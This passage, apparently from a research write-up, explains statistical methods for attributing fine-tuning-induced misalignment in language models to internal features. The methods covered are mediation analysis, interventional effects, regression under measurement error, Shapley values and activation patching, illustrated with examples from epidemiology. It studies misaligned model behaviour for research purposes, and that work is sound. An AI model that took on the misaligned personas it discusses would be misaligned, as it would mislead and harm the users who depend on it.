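The effect through the whole set is 1 in both models, and finding it doesn't require deciding on an order. It does require that the set and the answers have no common cause outside the set, except measured properties of the prompts that fine-tuning can't change. In *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown*, Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2020) handle variables that the treatment does change by adding each one to the set as another mediator.

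In *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators*, Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues (2025) compare methods only for the joint effect, which they acknowledge doesn't show what any particular mediator contributes. They argue that isolating one mediator would require working out the whole causal chain between the treatment and that mediator, which is rarely feasible. This is at least as difficult in a language model, where dozens of layers separate the input from the output.

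If the causal order of the mediators is known, the researcher can calculate what each one adds. Vansteelandt and Daniel describe the procedure for two mediators. The researcher first estimates everything that M₁ transmits, including anything it transmits through M₂, and then subtracts this from the effect of the pair to get the part that M₂ carries without M₁. In the chain, M₁ transmits 0.8 and M₂ adds 0.2. These two numbers have a definite meaning because they follow the causal order, whereas adding features in an arbitrary order gives arbitrary contributions.

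This sequential analysis assumes that the mediators have no unmeasured common cause. The analysis would again give 0.8 and 0.2 under the shared-source model, where the true figures are 0 and 1.

A finer division follows each path separately. With two ordered mediators there are four, and in a linear model without interactions each effect is the product of the slopes along the path:

| Path | Effect in the chain |
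|---|---|
| Fine-tuning → answers | 0 |
| Fine-tuning → M₁ → answers | 0 |
| Fine-tuning → M₂ → answers | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning → M₁ → M₂ → answers | 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

When mediators interact, the total effect can be divided among the paths in more than one way. Even a single mediator has two indirect effects, depending on whether the rest of the model is in its base or fine-tuned state. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues show in *Causal mediation analysis with multiple mediators* that with two ordered mediators, each of the four paths has eight versions. Of the 4,096 ways to pick one version per path, 24 add up to the total effect. Their formula for the number of such decompositions with n mediators is (2ⁿ)!, which gives 40,320 for three mediators.

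The choice may matter little in practice. Daniel and colleagues studied 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk, where heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.6 mmHg. The path through a liver enzyme alone accounted for 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg of this in all eight versions of the estimate, because the interactions were weak. Features that work mainly in combination would give a much wider range.

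### The recanting witness

Some paths can't be measured from ordinary data even if the order is known and nothing is hidden. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) identified the cause in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, using an example about the AIDS drug AZT. In it, AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both treatments affect survival. Of the two conditions, only pneumonia also affects survival directly.

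Suppose we want to know how much of AZT's effect on survival passes through antibiotics. We would have to block that route and leave the others open. Antibiotic use would then depend on the pneumonia the patient would have had without AZT, while survival would depend directly on the pneumonia the patient has with it, so pneumonia would need two values at once. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. The painkiller route doesn't have this problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

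A sarcasm feature that raises the persona feature and affects the answers directly is also a recanting witness. In the mixed state Y(1, M(0)), the persona feature depends on the sarcasm value from the base model, while the direct route uses the sarcasm value from the fine-tuned model. The researcher needs to know how these two values are related on each prompt.

To see why, let each feature be either high or low. Sarcasm is high on 20% of prompts in the base model and 60% in the fine-tuned model. The persona feature is high exactly when sarcasm is, and an answer is misaligned only if both are high. The total effect is 40 points. In the mixed state, an answer is misaligned only if sarcasm is high on that prompt in both models:

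- If the base model's 20% all lie within the fine-tuned model's 60%, the mixed state has 20% misalignment, and the persona feature mediates 60 − 20 = 40 points.
- If the two groups of prompts don't overlap, the mixed state has no misalignment, and the feature mediates 60 points.

Someone who saw each prompt in only one of the models would know the 20% and the 60% but not the overlap. Avin and colleagues prove that controlled experiments can't reveal the overlap either, since an experiment never shows the same patient both with and without the drug. They mention linear models as an exception. If a unit of each feature has the same effect on every prompt, the averages are enough without the overlap.

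Daniel and colleagues show that, under their other assumptions, the only unknown is how the early mediator's value with the exposure relates to its value without it. In their study of men in Izhevsk, they had to try every strength of that relationship, from none to perfect. Researchers who work on language models can observe the relationship because they have a reading from each model for every prompt.

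Paired readings don't reveal hidden common causes, which can create the same conflict between two variables that a recanting witness creates within one (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018, *Graphical models for mediation analysis*). For example, if an unmeasured feature affects both the persona reading and the answers, the analysis would again require that feature to be in two states at once.

Statisticians have also proposed substitutes that ordinary data can identify. One, the recanting-twin effect, replaces the witness's value on one of its two routes with a random draw from the same distribution. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, show that these effects equal the natural ones if the outcome is linear and the witness doesn't interact with the later mediator. They also simulated 320 non-linear settings in which a path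 could help some individuals and harm others. Depending on the scenario, the recanting-twin and natural effects had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's two values. Paired readings provide that correlation, so a researcher who has both models has little reason to use the substitute.

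### Interventional effects

Vansteelandt and Daniel's own proposal doesn't need a known order. Instead of giving M₁ the value it would have had on this prompt in the other model, the analyst gives it a random draw from its readings in that model on similar prompts. With the fine-tuned model running, the steps are:

1. Draw M₂ from its base-model readings. Change the source of M₁'s draws from the base model to the fine-tuned model. The change in Y is the interventional indirect effect through M₁.
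2. Keep drawing M₁ from its fine-tuned readings, and make the same change for M₂. The change in Y is the interventional indirect effect through M₂.

The analyst draws values for the two features independently. But for the direct effect, the analyst draws them together from the base model's readings and compares the fine-tuned model with the base model. Whatever remains of the total effect comes from a change in how the two features depend on each other.

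The interventional effect through M₁ includes every route by which fine-tuning affects M₁, but excludes anything M₁ does by changing M₂, because the analyst draws M₂ separately. In the chain, the interventional effect is therefore 0 for M₁ and 1 for M₂, the same as in the joint regression. The two agree in linear models generally, where *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* (2023) gives the interventional effect through a mediator as the mediator's shift multiplied by its slope in the joint regression. So the joint estimate has a clear meaning even when nobody knows the order of the mediators, but it isn't the amount of misalignment that would disappear if someone reset M₁ and let the later layers respond.

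The assumptions are fairly weak. Fine-tuning must have no unmeasured common cause with the mediators or the answers, which is guaranteed when both models run the same prompts. The mediators as a group must also have no unmeasured common cause with the answers. The mediators may affect one another in either direction and may share hidden causes with one another. The analysis needs no assumption about cross-world combinations.

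### The effect of a change in dependence

If the outcome is linear apart from a product term dM₁M₂, the dependence term is:

d × (covariance of M₁ and M₂ in the fine-tuned model − their covariance in the base model)

Suppose that d is 10 points and that fine-tuning raises the covariance of the persona and sarcasm features from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing either feature's average. The two features now tend to be high on the same prompts. Misalignment rises by 10 × 0.6 = 6 points, all of it in the dependence term. Selecting features by their average shift would miss both features.

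The term is zero in this linear case if the features don't interact or if their covariance stays the same. Loh and colleagues show that if the outcome is instead linear on a log scale and the mediators are normally distributed, a change in covariance is enough to produce a dependence effect whenever both mediators have main effects.

Vansteelandt and Daniel found a large dependence effect in data on 29,580 English women with breast cancer. After adjustment for region and year, women in affluent areas were 2.8 percentage points more likely to survive for a year. One mediator was age and cancer stage at diagnosis, and the other was whether the woman had major surgery. The table divides the 2.8 points in two ways, with rounded figures:

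| Part of the difference | Sequential analysis | Interventional effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mediator | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Age and stage | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Surgery | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Dependence of surgery on age and stage | – | 0.7 |

Among poorer women, those with advanced cancer were much less likely to have major surgery. This association was weaker among richer women. The 0.7 points are the expected improvement if doctors' decisions for poorer women depended on age and stage as they do for richer women. Changing the overall rate of surgery would make almost no difference. The sequential analysis divides the effect without a separate dependence term, and must also assume that age, stage and surgery have no unmeasured common cause.

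### Limits of random draws

An indirect effect defined with random draws of the mediator can be nonzero even when no individual has an indirect effect. Miles (2022) proves this for the single-mediator version in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, and argues that an indirect effect should be zero when no individual has one.

Suppose half the prompts are about cooking and half about medicine. Fine-tuning raises a persona feature by 2 units on the cooking prompts only, and the feature adds 6 points of misalignment per unit on the medical prompts only, so no answer changes because of the feature. But if the analyst draws the feature's values from all the prompts together, the values used for the medical prompts also rise by 1 unit on average, and the estimated effect is 3 points. Drawing only from prompts on the same subject gives the correct estimate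 of zero. The more closely the prompts match, the closer the interventional effect through a single mediator comes to the natural one. A regression can't use perfect matches, however, because each prompt has only one reading in each model, so there is nothing to compare.

The method also depends partly on the order of the features. In the two steps above, the analyst draws M₂ from the base model when measuring M₁, but M₁ from the fine-tuned model when measuring M₂. If the features interact, swapping their labels changes the results. Loh and colleagues avoid this by always drawing the other mediators from the untreated condition, but this adds a remainder term.

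*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adapts interventional effects to neural networks. Its system converts a frozen model's last internal layer into one vector per concept and computes the output from those vectors alone. For an aircraft controller, the concepts included climbing and diving. The vectors are the mediators. They all come from the same activations but can't cause one another, and the activations affect the output only through them.

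A table of shortlisted SAE latents may omit some of the routes by which the shared source influences the answer, since that influence can also pass through the rest of the layer and other tokens. The interventional estimates for those latents would then be biased, even if the analyst made no mistake about their order.

### Choosing an analysis

The choices below assume that the features are separate variables and that the researcher has run the same prompts through both models.

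| Causal situation | Question | Analysis | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order, known or unknown | How much do these features carry together? | Joint effect of the whole set | The set and the answers have no unmeasured common cause |
| Same layer and token, shared source | How much does this feature carry? | Joint regression with its same-layer neighbours | The shared source affects the answers only through features in the regression |
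| An early feature may cause later ones | How much does the early feature carry in all? | Regression that leaves out the later features | The regression includes every common cause of the early feature and the answers |
| Known order, no hidden common causes | What does each feature add to the earlier ones? | Sequential analysis | The features have no unmeasured common cause |
| Known order, with a recanting witness | How much follows one particular path? | Path-specific effects, using paired readings if the model isn't linear | No hidden common causes among the features and the answers |
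| Unknown order, or features that affect each other during writing | How much does each feature carry other than through the rest of the set? | Interventional effects, including the dependence term | The set and the answers have no unmeasured common cause |
| Early and late features with a possible hidden common cause | What would happen if someone reset the early feature? | Direct intervention on the early feature | The intervention changes only that feature at its own layer |

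## When joint estimates are unstable or credit the wrong feature

A researcher can adjust for the right features and still get a poor estimate. If two readings are strongly correlated, detecting a real mediator with a joint regression may take far more prompts than the researcher has. If a reading is noisy, the regression may attribute most of the effect to a feature that does nothing, and more prompts will only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

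### Variance inflation

A joint regression estimates b₁ from the part of M₁ that M₂ does not predict. When the two readings have a within-model correlation of ρ, that part has only 1 − ρ² of M₁'s variance. The sampling variance of the estimate grows by the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The standard error grows by the square root of this factor. Suppose a feature adds 3 points of misalignment per unit, and the standard error would be 1 point if the feature were uncorrelated with its neighbour:

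| Correlation | VIF | Standard error | Effect divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 0.9 |

An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. This feature's estimate would typically be significant only in the first row, although its true effect is 3 points in all three. At a correlation of 0.95, the confidence interval around an estimate of 3 runs from about −3 to 9 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or with an effect three times the true size. Someone who took this as evidence that the feature has no effect and dropped it would wrongly credit much of its effect to its neighbour.

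Variance inflation can also make every mediator in a set non-significant, even when the set as a whole clearly mediates part of the effect. Breunig and colleagues' mediators of the overlap with ADHD fit this pattern.

With more than two features, the factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a reading's variance that the other columns predict. Pairwise correlations may not reveal the problem. A reading that is nearly the sum of three uncorrelated readings of equal variance correlates at only 0.58 with each of them, but together they predict it almost perfectly.

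More prompts make the joint estimates more precise. When two features have a correlation of 0.8, the researcher needs 2.8 times as many prompts to match the standard error for uncorrelated features, and at 0.95 about ten times as many.

### When the two models' readings hardly overlap

A feature can also be too strongly correlated with the treatment. Because the indirect effect is ab, any error in b is magnified when the shift a is large. With equal numbers of independent rows from each model and a within-model variance of 1, the sampling variance of the direct effect grows by a factor of 1 + a²/4. This factor is 2 for a shift of 2 units and 10 for a shift of 6.

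A large shift also causes a problem that more prompts can't solve. Suppose the feature's readings average 0 in the base model and 6 in the fine-tuned model, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and misalignment jumps by 20 points once the reading passes 3. The feature then mediates the entire effect. But only about one prompt in 700 in either model has a reading on the other side of 3 from that model's average, so within each model the reading barely predicts the answers. The regression slope is about 0.1 points per unit, which attributes about half a point to the feature and the other 19.5 to the direct effect.

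The positivity condition fails when the two models' readings barely overlap, so the researcher should plot the readings before fitting anything. If there is little overlap, checkpoints saved partway through fine-tuning may supply intermediate readings, though these checkpoints also differ from the final model in other ways.

### A noisy mediator and a precise bystander

A direction built from too few texts can pick up a little of other features as well as the concept. Those features vary from prompt to prompt, which makes the reading noisy. The reading's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the concept itself.

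Suppose a feature T causes all of the fine-tuning effect, so Y = T. Another feature, B, has no effect on the answers but has a within-model correlation of 0.8 with T. Fine-tuning raises both features by one unit, and each has a within-model variance of 1. The researcher measures B perfectly but measures T with noise of variance 1, so the measured T has a variance of 2 and a reliability of 0.5.

The joint regression chooses slopes that match the covariances in the data:

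2b_T + 0.8b_B = 1

0.8b_T + b_B = 0.8

The solution is b_T = 0.265 and b_B = 0.588. Since both shifts are 1, the regression attributes 26.5% of the effect to the true mediator and 58.8% to the bystander, even though resetting B in the fine-tuned model would not change any answers. The remaining 14.7% appears as a direct effect.

The noise makes T's reading a poor guide to T. B is correlated with T, so it helps to predict the part of T that the reading misses, and the regression rewards it for that. Fairly modest noise is enough:

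| Reliability of T's reading | Share given to T | Share given to B | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 15% |

The bystander (B) gets the larger share when reliability is below about 0.69. Single-mediator analyses would not show the mistake, because at a reliability of 0.5 they give 50% for T and 80% for B.

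If both readings had a reliability of 0.5, the joint regression would give T 40%, B 24% and the direct effect 36%. The shares would still be wrong, but the order would be right. A comparison between two probes therefore depends partly on how reliably each feature is measured. If a researcher builds the persona direction from 1,000 stories and the sarcasm direction from eight, the persona feature has an advantage unrelated to what it does in the model. It is fairer to build both directions from the same number of texts, report both reliabilities, and check whether the ranking stays the same after adding noise to the more reliable reading.

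### Why more data makes it worse

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after adjustment for the recorded temperature. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced the correlation only to 0.33, and it remained significant. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to predict swimming pool deaths "over and above" heat.

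Larger samples raise this error rate, because the leftover association does exist in the readings and a bigger sample detects it more easily. A fine-tuning study can easily produce 30,000 rows. With that many observations, reliabilities of 0.8 and underlying correlations of only 0.2, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 25% instead of the intended 5%. At a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 76%.

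They also show that two noisy readings of one feature can both predict the outcome when the regression includes both, because each contains information that the other lacks. Interpretability researchers might take this result as evidence that the readings measure different things. With reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 between the feature and the outcome, and 300 observations, they would make this mistake more than 65% of the time. Joint significance is therefore not enough to establish that two features are separate, and this has to be checked directly.

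### Correcting for noise, and testing the correction

A researcher who knows the reliability can easily correct the estimates. In the example, T's reading has a variance of 2, and half of that is noise. Replacing the 2 in the first equation with 1 gives the right answer, b_T = 1 and b_B = 0.

Structural equation models do this more generally by treating each concept as a hidden variable with several imperfect measurements. Westfall and Yarkoni applied them to data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Three traits, such as extraversion, are supposed to be the same in both. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of each trait appeared to contribute independently to many of 60 kinds of behaviour, but almost no such cases remained in the structural models. For a language model, directions built from separate sets of texts could serve as the measurements. This method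 would not correct errors that all the measurements share, such as those caused by one model's writing habits if it produced all the texts.

A researcher with only one measurement has to assume a reliability, and should try a range of values. This is a sensitivity analysis. For the example, it gives:

| Assumed reliability of T's reading | Share given to T | Share given to B | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
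| 1 (no correction) | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 225% | −100% | −25% |

The bystander B ranks above T only if the assumed reliability of T's probe is above about 0.73, so a finding that B matters more than T depends on the probe being at least that reliable. Assuming too low a reliability over-corrects. In the last row, where the assumed reliability is 0.32, the equations have no solution because T and B would have to be perfectly correlated. The models in Westfall and Yarkoni's analyses also broke down when the assumed reliability was too low.

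### Reporting the group, or penalising large coefficients

The simplest remedy is to report the features' combined effect. In the measurement-error example, the pair's estimated share of the effect is 85%, when the true share is 100%. The separate estimates for each feature are much further from their true values. However, the combined estimate doesn't identify which feature to monitor or suppress. Researchers should define the group before seeing the estimates, because otherwise they will tend to choose features that make the total look impressive.

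Penalised regression gives each feature its own coefficient but discourages large coefficients. The lasso, the most common version, minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This stabilises the estimates and sets many of them to exactly zero, so the regression can include thousands of latents at once.

The lasso's zero coefficients are hard to interpret when features are correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) model the lasso as keeping only one feature from each correlated group, with the choice depending on how ties break. At moderate correlations the lasso may keep several, but a zero is still weak evidence that a latent does nothing. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero coefficients, so they are too small.

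Mediation adds a difficulty, since a feature needs both a and b. Most methods penalise the two paths separately. Jiang, Sankaran and He (2025), in *Joint Adaptive Penalty for Unbalanced Mediation Pathways*, point out that a mediator with a strong a and a weak b can then disappear, even if the product ab is worth having. They first make rough estimates of both paths, then divide the penalty on each bⱼ by a weight:

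wⱼ = |aⱼbⱼ|^γ + |bⱼ|^(2η)

The constants γ and η are chosen in advance, with γ larger than 2η. A feature with a large estimated indirect effect gets a large weight and so a light penalty. A similar weight applies to aⱼ. The method should retain latents that fine-tuning moves a long way but that have little effect per unit. But it can't correct bad initial estimates, because if noise has already given the bystander most of the credit, the bystander will also get the lighter penalty.

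### Replacing the features with combinations

Another approach is to replace correlated features with uncorrelated combinations of them. For example, the sum and difference of two readings with equal variance are always uncorrelated, so the researcher can estimate the effect of each without variance inflation.

Using the sum of two correlated features changes the question from what each feature does to what they do together. If fine-tuning raises both features equally, the pair's whole effect goes through their sum, whether one feature acts or both do. Only the slope on their difference distinguishes the two cases, and strongly correlated readings differ too little to estimate that slope well, so the original estimation problem remains.

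Neuroimaging researchers face an extreme version of this problem. In *High-dimensional Multivariate Mediation*, Chén, Crainiceanu and colleagues (2015) studied which parts of the brain mediate the effect of heat on reported pain. Across 1,149 trials, 33 people rated the pain of a stimulus of 44.3 to 49.3 °C on the forearm. Each trial had measurements of brain activity at 206,777 locations. Their method looks for "directions of mediation", which are sets of weights on these locations. The first direction is chosen so that the weighted sum of brain activity best fits two regressions at once, one predicting the sum from temperature and the other predicting pain from temperature and the sum. Each later direction is chosen the same way but must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

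Unlike ordinary principal components, which only capture variation in the mediators, these directions depend on the treatment and the outcome as well. They have several costs:

- A direction mixes many locations, so its indirect effect doesn't belong to any one of them.
- Reversing all the weights gives the same fit. The indirect effect is unchanged, since a and b both change sign, but nobody can say from the fit alone whether a direction represents more of something or less of it.
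- The calculation was not feasible on all the locations, so Chén and colleagues had to compress the data first. A later study, *The DNA methylation landscape of the human oxytocin receptor gene (OXTR)*, compressed its data to 20 components because using every site gave unstable results.
- The model has no interaction between treatment and mediator, which would be a risky assumption when fine-tuning may have changed how later layers respond to a feature.

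Directions with perpendicular weights can also have correlated readings, as the two-neuron examples showed, so a researcher should check the correlations before analysing the directions one at a time.

*Sparse Principal Component based High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2018) proposes combinations that each use only a few of the original mediators. These are easier to describe, but they are still combinations rather than individual mediators. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional causal mediation analysis by partial sum statistic and sample splitting strategy*, conclude that existing methods either are hard to interpret or prioritise mediators poorly.

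### Removing the overlap between vectors

With language models, researchers can alter the directions themselves by subtracting from each one its projection onto the span of the others. They then use the remainder for reading or steering.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, did this for three components of empathy: emotional reactions, interpretations of the other person's situation, and explorations, which are mostly follow-up questions. They built a difference-of-means direction for each component from 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring replies. At layer 15 of three models, the cosines between the exploration and interpretation directions ranged from −0.45 to −0.53 before trimming and from +0.45 to +0.53 after it. The cosines between the emotional reaction and interpretation directions also changed sign, ranging from −0.25 to −0.32 before trimming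 and from +0.24 to +0.30 after it.

The reversal follows from the algebra of trimming, so it isn't evidence about empathy. If two vectors v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and cosine c, trimming each against the other gives v₁ − cv₂ and v₂ − cv₁. Their dot product is c − c − c + c³ = −c(1 − c²), and each has a squared length of 1 − c², so their cosine is −c. The three-vector version of this calculation reproduces the trimmed cosines for Llama. Each trimmed vector is perpendicular to the other original vectors, but not to their trimmed versions. Trimming can therefore isolate one direction at a time, but it doesn't produce a mutually perpendicular set.

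Ha and colleagues also steered Llama with the trimmed vectors, after stretching them back to their original lengths. A classifier scored each component of the replies from 0 to 2:

| Component | Gain from original vector | Gain from trimmed vector | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.080 | 0.105 | 131% |
| Explorations | 0.570 | 0.480 | 84% |
| Interpretations | 0.320 | 0.160 | 50% |

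The 131% reflects a difference of only 0.025 on a very small effect, so it is best to treat it as no change. For interpretations, trimming removed about 14% of the vector's length but half of its effect. That half came from the part of the vector shared with the other two components. Trimming credits none of the three with this shared effect, and the experiment can't show which of them should get the credit.

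Much of the overlap may have come from the texts, because replies that scored high on one component tended to differ on the others too. When Ha and colleagues chose replies so that the high and low groups had identical scores on the other components, the cosine between exploration and interpretation weakened from −0.41 to −0.14. Steering towards exploration then reduced emotional reactions by 0.05 instead of 0.12, and still increased exploration. They ran this check on one model with one random seed, but the result suggests balancing the texts before trimming any vectors.

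Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, tested two candidate causes of jealousy in eight models, the other person's superiority and the activity's relevance to the narrator's self-image. They built each vector from up to 200 pairs of short scenarios and included the day of the week, Tuesday or Thursday, as a placebo. After trimming the three factor vectors against one another, they regressed the jealousy reading on the three factor readings. Superiority and relevance had large coefficients, with relevance counting for more in later layers, while the weekday's coefficient was close to zero. Steering experiments showed the same pattern.

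The weekday placebo is a useful test, but it is easy to pass because Shou and Guan varied the weekday independently of the other factors. An irrelevant feature gets undeserved credit only when it is correlated with a real cause, so a harder placebo would be an irrelevant detail that usually accompanies superiority. They also report no results with untrimmed vectors, so it is unclear how much the trimming mattered. Finally, the regression has no interaction term for the two causes, although the scenarios' jealousy labels depend on their combination: 5 out of 5 when both are present, 2 for superiority alone, and 1 otherwise.

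### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the share each feature adds over all possible orders of adding the features, so researchers don't have to choose one. It is attractive because the features' values always add up to the set's share.

Shapley values can still be wrong about individual features. In the earlier case where only M₂ acts and the correlation is 0.8, M₁ adds 80 points if it goes first and none if it goes second, so the Shapley division gives 40% of the effect to a feature that does nothing. Averaging over orders divides the credit without measuring what would happen if someone reset the feature. It also takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million subsets.

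Caraker and colleagues prove a more general limit on ranking correlated features. They consider many predictive models trained on the same data with different random seeds, each of which gives every feature an importance score. They define three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in the model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every trained model.
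- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j has the higher score in some trained model and k has the higher score in another. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j first for every model, including the one where k has the higher score, so it is not faithful to that model.

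The result depends mainly on the assumption, which Caraker and colleagues show holds when the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the data's distribution unchanged and the training procedure treats them alike. Each of the two possible rankings then occurs half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they propose averaging the scores over at least 25 models and accepting ties between interchangeable features.

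In a fine-tuning study, the trained models would come from separate fine-tuning runs. If the persona feature carries more of the effect than the sarcasm feature in one run and less in another, no single ranking of the two features is correct for both runs. Two features with a correlation of 0.8 may still not be interchangeable. If the persona feature carries more of the effect in every run, the theorem doesn't apply to the pair, and a ranking can put the persona feature first. A claim about one released model doesn't need to hold across runs.

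### Six methods on the same data

*Comparison of methods for mediation analysis with multiple correlated mediators* (Appah, Long and colleagues, 2024) tested six estimators on simulated data with a yes-or-no outcome, which is also how many studies score misalignment. The two mediators did not affect each other, and their residual correlation was 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They were both continuous, both binary, or one of each, and some scenarios included an interaction between them. Each of the 16 scenarios had 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people.

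Only two of the six methods estimate each mediator's own effect. Jérolon and colleagues' method had the lowest bias for the joint indirect effect, but its confidence intervals for the individual effects contained the true value far less often than the intended 95%. The other method, which uses numerical integration, did better on individual effects in most scenarios, but its estimates of the total effect were typically off by more than 10%. Two standard regression approaches did badly even on the joint effect. With continuous mediators, their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 30% of the time in some scenarios.

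In Appah and colleagues' study, the type of mediator affected the methods' performance more than the correlation between mediators did. The study included only binary and normally distributed mediators, all measured without error, so it doesn't show which method would work best on SAE latents, which are zero on most tokens and occasionally large.

They then applied four of the methods to 5,346 Americans to test whether smoking, exercise and two diet scores mediate the link between low income and high blood pressure. The diet scores had a correlation of −0.63. Two methods estimated that the mediators together raised the risk by about 2%, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The other two estimated a 0.6% reduction and a 3.6% increase, but both intervals included zero, so whether the analysis found any mediation depended entirely on the method.

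## Patching features between the base and the fine-tuned model

Patching sets a feature in the fine-tuned model to its base-model value, so the researcher can grade the model's answers in this mixed state instead of inferring them from a regression. This prevents hidden common causes of the feature and the answers from biasing the estimate. The features' separate shares of the effect still may not add up to their joint share, because features can act through one another or have different effects in combination.

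### The procedure

Let h_F and h_B be the activations of the fine-tuned and base models at the same layer and token, and let v be a direction of length 1. To reset the feature, the researcher runs the fine-tuned model and replaces h_F with:

h_F + (v·h_B − v·h_F)v

After the patch, the activation's component along v equals the base model's, and nothing perpendicular to v changes at that layer. The later layers compute the answer from the patched activation. To patch an SAE latent with direction d, the researcher adds d times the difference between the latent's activations in the two models (base minus fine-tuned).

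The reverse patch inserts the feature's fine-tuned value into the base model. This measures how much of the fine-tuning effect the feature's change produces by itself, whereas resetting the feature measures how much of the effect disappears without that change.

To reset several features together, the researcher replaces the fine-tuned model's activation h_F with h_F + P(h_B − h_F), where h_B is the base model's activation and P projects onto the span of the features' directions. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) replaces all of one layer's activations with the other model's, which is the coarsest version of this method. When the features' directions are not orthogonal, resetting only one feature requires shifting the activation along the vector that changes that feature's reading but not the others'.

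Each feature can be in its base or fine-tuned state, and so can the rest of the model, so two features give eight combinations and twenty give about two million. With that many combinations, the practical minimum is to patch each feature alone and then all of them together, both from the base model into the fine-tuned model and in reverse.

If each model generated its own text, the texts would diverge and the models' internal values would no longer be comparable. The researcher can instead run both models on the text the patched model has written so far. The fullest version of the method in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) does this for every generated token. Another useful check is to patch a model's own values back into itself, which should change nothing. In *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026), this check reproduced the original outputs exactly.

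### Which problems patching solves

Patching compares answers to the same prompt from the same weights, with only the reading changed. A hostile prompt that raises the persona reading and also worsens the answers by another route can therefore distort a regression but not this comparison. Patching also distinguishes the shared-source and chain models, which gave identical data, because resetting M₁ changes the answers only in the chain.

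Patching doesn't correct errors in the estimated direction. Suppose fine-tuning shifts activations only along v, and the estimate of v has a cosine of 0.8 with v. The shift's projection onto the estimate is 0.8 times as long as the shift, and removing that projection undoes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the shift along v. In general, the patch undoes a share equal to the squared cosine between the estimate and the true direction. If the errors are random, this squared cosine is also the expected cosine between two independent estimates, which was about 0.43 for directions built from eight stories per side. A patch along such a direction could miss more than half of the feature's effect.

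Even with perfect feature directions, the effects of patching features one at a time may not add up to the effect of patching them together. One reason is that a path through both features counts towards each feature's individual effect, as in the chain. The other is interaction between the features, which also makes patching from the base model into the fine-tuned model give a different result from patching the other way.

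### Why resetting and inserting give different answers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out what each direction of patching measures when the treatment is a change of prompt. They compare an original prompt a with a counterfactual prompt a′, and their mediators are mostly attention heads:

- **Noising** runs the model on a and gives the head its value from a′. The fall in the outcome is the natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).
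- **Denoising** runs the model on a′ and gives the head its value from a. The rise in the outcome is the pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

Noising corresponds to resetting a feature in the fine-tuned model, and denoising to inserting it into the base model. The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. In the earlier four-state table for the persona feature, the three quantities are 12, 4 and 8 points.

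Interaction arises because each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the rest of that total bypasses it. Patching a head changes its contribution but not the bypass, and the later layers respond to the two together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that:

INT = δ_M′ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is a matrix of the outcome's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the head or the bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers behave linearly in that region. It tends to be small when the two prompts are similar.

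The size of the interaction determines whether NIE and PIE rank the heads in the same order. The table gives the rank correlation between them for several tasks:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
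| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
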